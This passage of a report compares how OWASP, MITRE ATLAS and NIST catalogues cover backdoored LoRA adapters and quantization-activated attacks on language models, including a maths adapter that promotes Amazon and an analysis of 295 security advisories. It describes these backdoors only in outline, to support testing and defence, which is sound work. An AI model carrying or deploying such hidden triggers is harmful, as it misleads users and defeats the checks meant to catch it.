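| MITRE, AI Red Team (M0035) | repeat the exercise when the system, its components or its deployment environment change | examples of such changes |

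M0035, which MITRE added on 21 July 2026, is the best match. Quantizing a model or loading a second adapter changes a component, so a team that followed this advice literally would test again after either step. M0022 is the most useful for the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, because it covers the moment the harm appears.

Each optional adapter doubles the number of possible configurations. Suppose a company runs one base model in three formats and lets its staff switch five adapters on or off. The adapters can be combined in 32 ways, which makes 96 configurations across the three formats. At half an hour each, testing them all would take 48 hours. If the company approved only four configurations and set its server to refuse the rest, testing would take two hours.

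An inventory of approved configurations would also help after a public warning. MITRE recommends an AI bill of materials partly because it speeds up the response to reported vulnerabilities. If researchers exposed a pair of colluding adapters, a company that listed its adapters separately would know it had both, but not whether any of its systems had ever loaded them together.

### How the catalogues are joined

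Many companies use more than one catalogue, so the links between them affect which advice their staff find. In the 2025 edition, OWASP put links to other frameworks in each entry. According to Invicti, the nine-framework appendix in the 2026 edition replaces these links and cites a fixed version of each framework. Besides ATLAS, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, it covers:

- ATT&CK and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of types of software flaw), both from MITRE
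- three other OWASP projects, on agents, data security and scoring vulnerabilities
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

AI 100-2 isn't among the nine that the appendix covers. Cyber Security News lists eight of them, without AI 100-2, and SC Media confirms the total. OWASP's page for the edition mentions NIST without naming a document, so a reader could easily assume that AI 100-2 is included.

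Fixed versions prevent confusion when risk numbers change meaning. RAND, an American research organisation, publishes tables that match security controls to OWASP risks. The tables use an older list in which LLM03 was training data poisoning, and that number has changed meaning twice since. RAND prints each name beside its number, so a reader can identify the risk. Software that matched the numbers alone would link RAND's advice on reviewing changes to training data with the wrong risk.

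But fixed versions also go out of date. Cunningham reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. MITRE revised T0018 to cover "deployment conditions" only three days before OWASP published its 2026 edition. The appendix therefore probably cites an earlier version, which lacks the phrase that best fits compression-activated attacks.

OWASP also maintains a larger, separate resource, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Its description, too, mentions NIST without naming a document. An earlier description, reproduced in PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, lists 20 frameworks, four of them NIST documents. AI 100-2 is not among them, though OWASP may have added it since.

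The Crosswalk is meant to lead readers to controls, and AI 100-2 mainly classifies attacks, so leaving AI 100-2 out is understandable. But the omission means that someone who starts from OWASP's supply chain entry and follows the known links won't reach NIST's warning about quantization.

### Following a malicious adapter through the links

The maths adapter built by Liu, Liu and colleagues, which mentioned Amazon when users asked about OpenAI, shows what information these links can lose. An analyst who finds this adapter on a company's server might start from LLM03:2025, which references "ML Supply Chain Compromise", apparently an older name for ATLAS's T0010.

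| Step | What the analyst reads | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. LLM03:2025 | a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise a base model | the trigger and the effect |
| 2. T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise | attackers can compromise hardware, data, software or models | the adapter |
| 3. T0010.003, Model | victims often download a model and fine-tune it | the fact that the base model is genuine |
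| 4. Controls linked to T0010.003 | require signed model files, and test acquired models for backdoor triggers | which file to test, and what to load it with |

By the last step, the analyst has good general advice but could easily apply it to the wrong file. OWASP's original wording was a better guide to which file to test than the page it led to. The base model would pass every test because nothing is wrong with it. The adapter can't run alone, so the analyst has to load it on the base model and search the combined model for the trigger.

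Mapping from ATLAS to OWASP loses even more detail. An analyst looking for the OWASP risk that matches T0010.003 would find an entry that also covers outdated libraries and unclear licences. The 2026 appendix can't fully solve this if it maps only whole risks, because every supply chain problem would then have the same links.

### What 295 security advisories show

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how OWASP's categories work in practice. The researchers collected 295 GitHub Security Advisories (public notices of flaws in software packages) that mentioned LLM-related terms and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. They removed 35 that affected unrelated software and drew a random sample of 100 from the rest. Two of the researchers then independently labelled each advisory in the sample with OWASP's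 2025 categories.

Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20. Data and model poisoning had only seven. The two labellers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore apply the categories fairly consistently, at least with the detailed guidelines that Shifat and colleagues wrote for the task.

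Consistent labels aren't necessarily informative, though. The 44 supply chain advisories involved 37 different types of software weakness. The two most common were letting an attacker run operating system commands and failing to require a login, which need different fixes. Even the poisoning label often went to ordinary software flaws, including four cases of unsafe deserialization, the problem with pickle files.

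The labellers could also mark an advisory "miscellaneous" if it fitted none of the ten categories. Shifat and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it must have been at least eight times, given their other figures. The ten categories received 136 labels. Of the 37 advisories with more than one label, seven had at least three, so these 37 account for at least 81 labels. That leaves at most 55 for the 63 advisories with a single label, so at least eight of those must have been marked miscellaneous.

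The study can't show how well the categories fit quantized, merged or adapter-based models. An advisory describes a flaw in a package such as vLLM or Ollama, usually with a list of affected versions, so a malicious adapter would rarely get one. The low count for poisoning may therefore reflect what advisories cover rather than the true risk. The sample also excludes undiscovered and undisclosed problems.

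### Should the catalogues add specific entries?

General headings have lasted well. OWASP has kept a supply chain category through every renumbering described above, and its 2025 wording about hidden malicious features covers the attacks in *All-in-One*, which came out later. A narrower entry about one GGUF quantization type could become obsolete as soon as users switched to another type.

Longer lists are also harder to use, and ATLAS already has more techniques than a small security team can prepare for. The advisory study suggests that such a team should usually work on ordinary software flaws first, since those are turning up in real packages and there is no known victim of a quantization-activated attack. A specific entry could also give false confidence if a company tested one 4-bit format, recorded the risk as dealt with and then deployed a different one.

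On the other hand, people are more likely to test for something they have heard of. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026). A sentence there about testing quantized copies would probably reach more developers than any of the research papers on the attack.

A specific name would also help with purchasing. A contract that requires "protection against supply chain attacks" is hard to enforce, because a supplier could satisfy it with signatures and an inventory. A buyer who knew about compression-activated attacks could ask the supplier which formats it has tested and what the results were for each.

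A missing label can create a lot of work for anyone counting incidents. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a flaw involves an LLM, so for the advisory study, Shifat and colleagues had to review 133 packages by hand before they could start labelling.

MITRE's T0018 already has both a general definition and a specific sub-technique for altered prompt templates. MITRE could add another sub-technique for compression-activated attacks without renumbering the existing entries. Cunningham reports that the ATLAS website now makes it easier to propose techniques and lets users filter them by maturity. A team short of time could hide attacks known only from research, which weakens the objection about long lists, but the teams most in need of a reminder might then never see the new entry.

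OWASP would probably do more good by changing a countermeasure than by adding an entry. It already advises companies to red-team a third-party model for their planned use. Adding "in the format and with the adapters you will deploy" would make that advice cover both test cases, as well as any compression method that becomes popular later. This change wouldn't help anyone count incidents, so there would still be a case for a separate ATLAS identifier.
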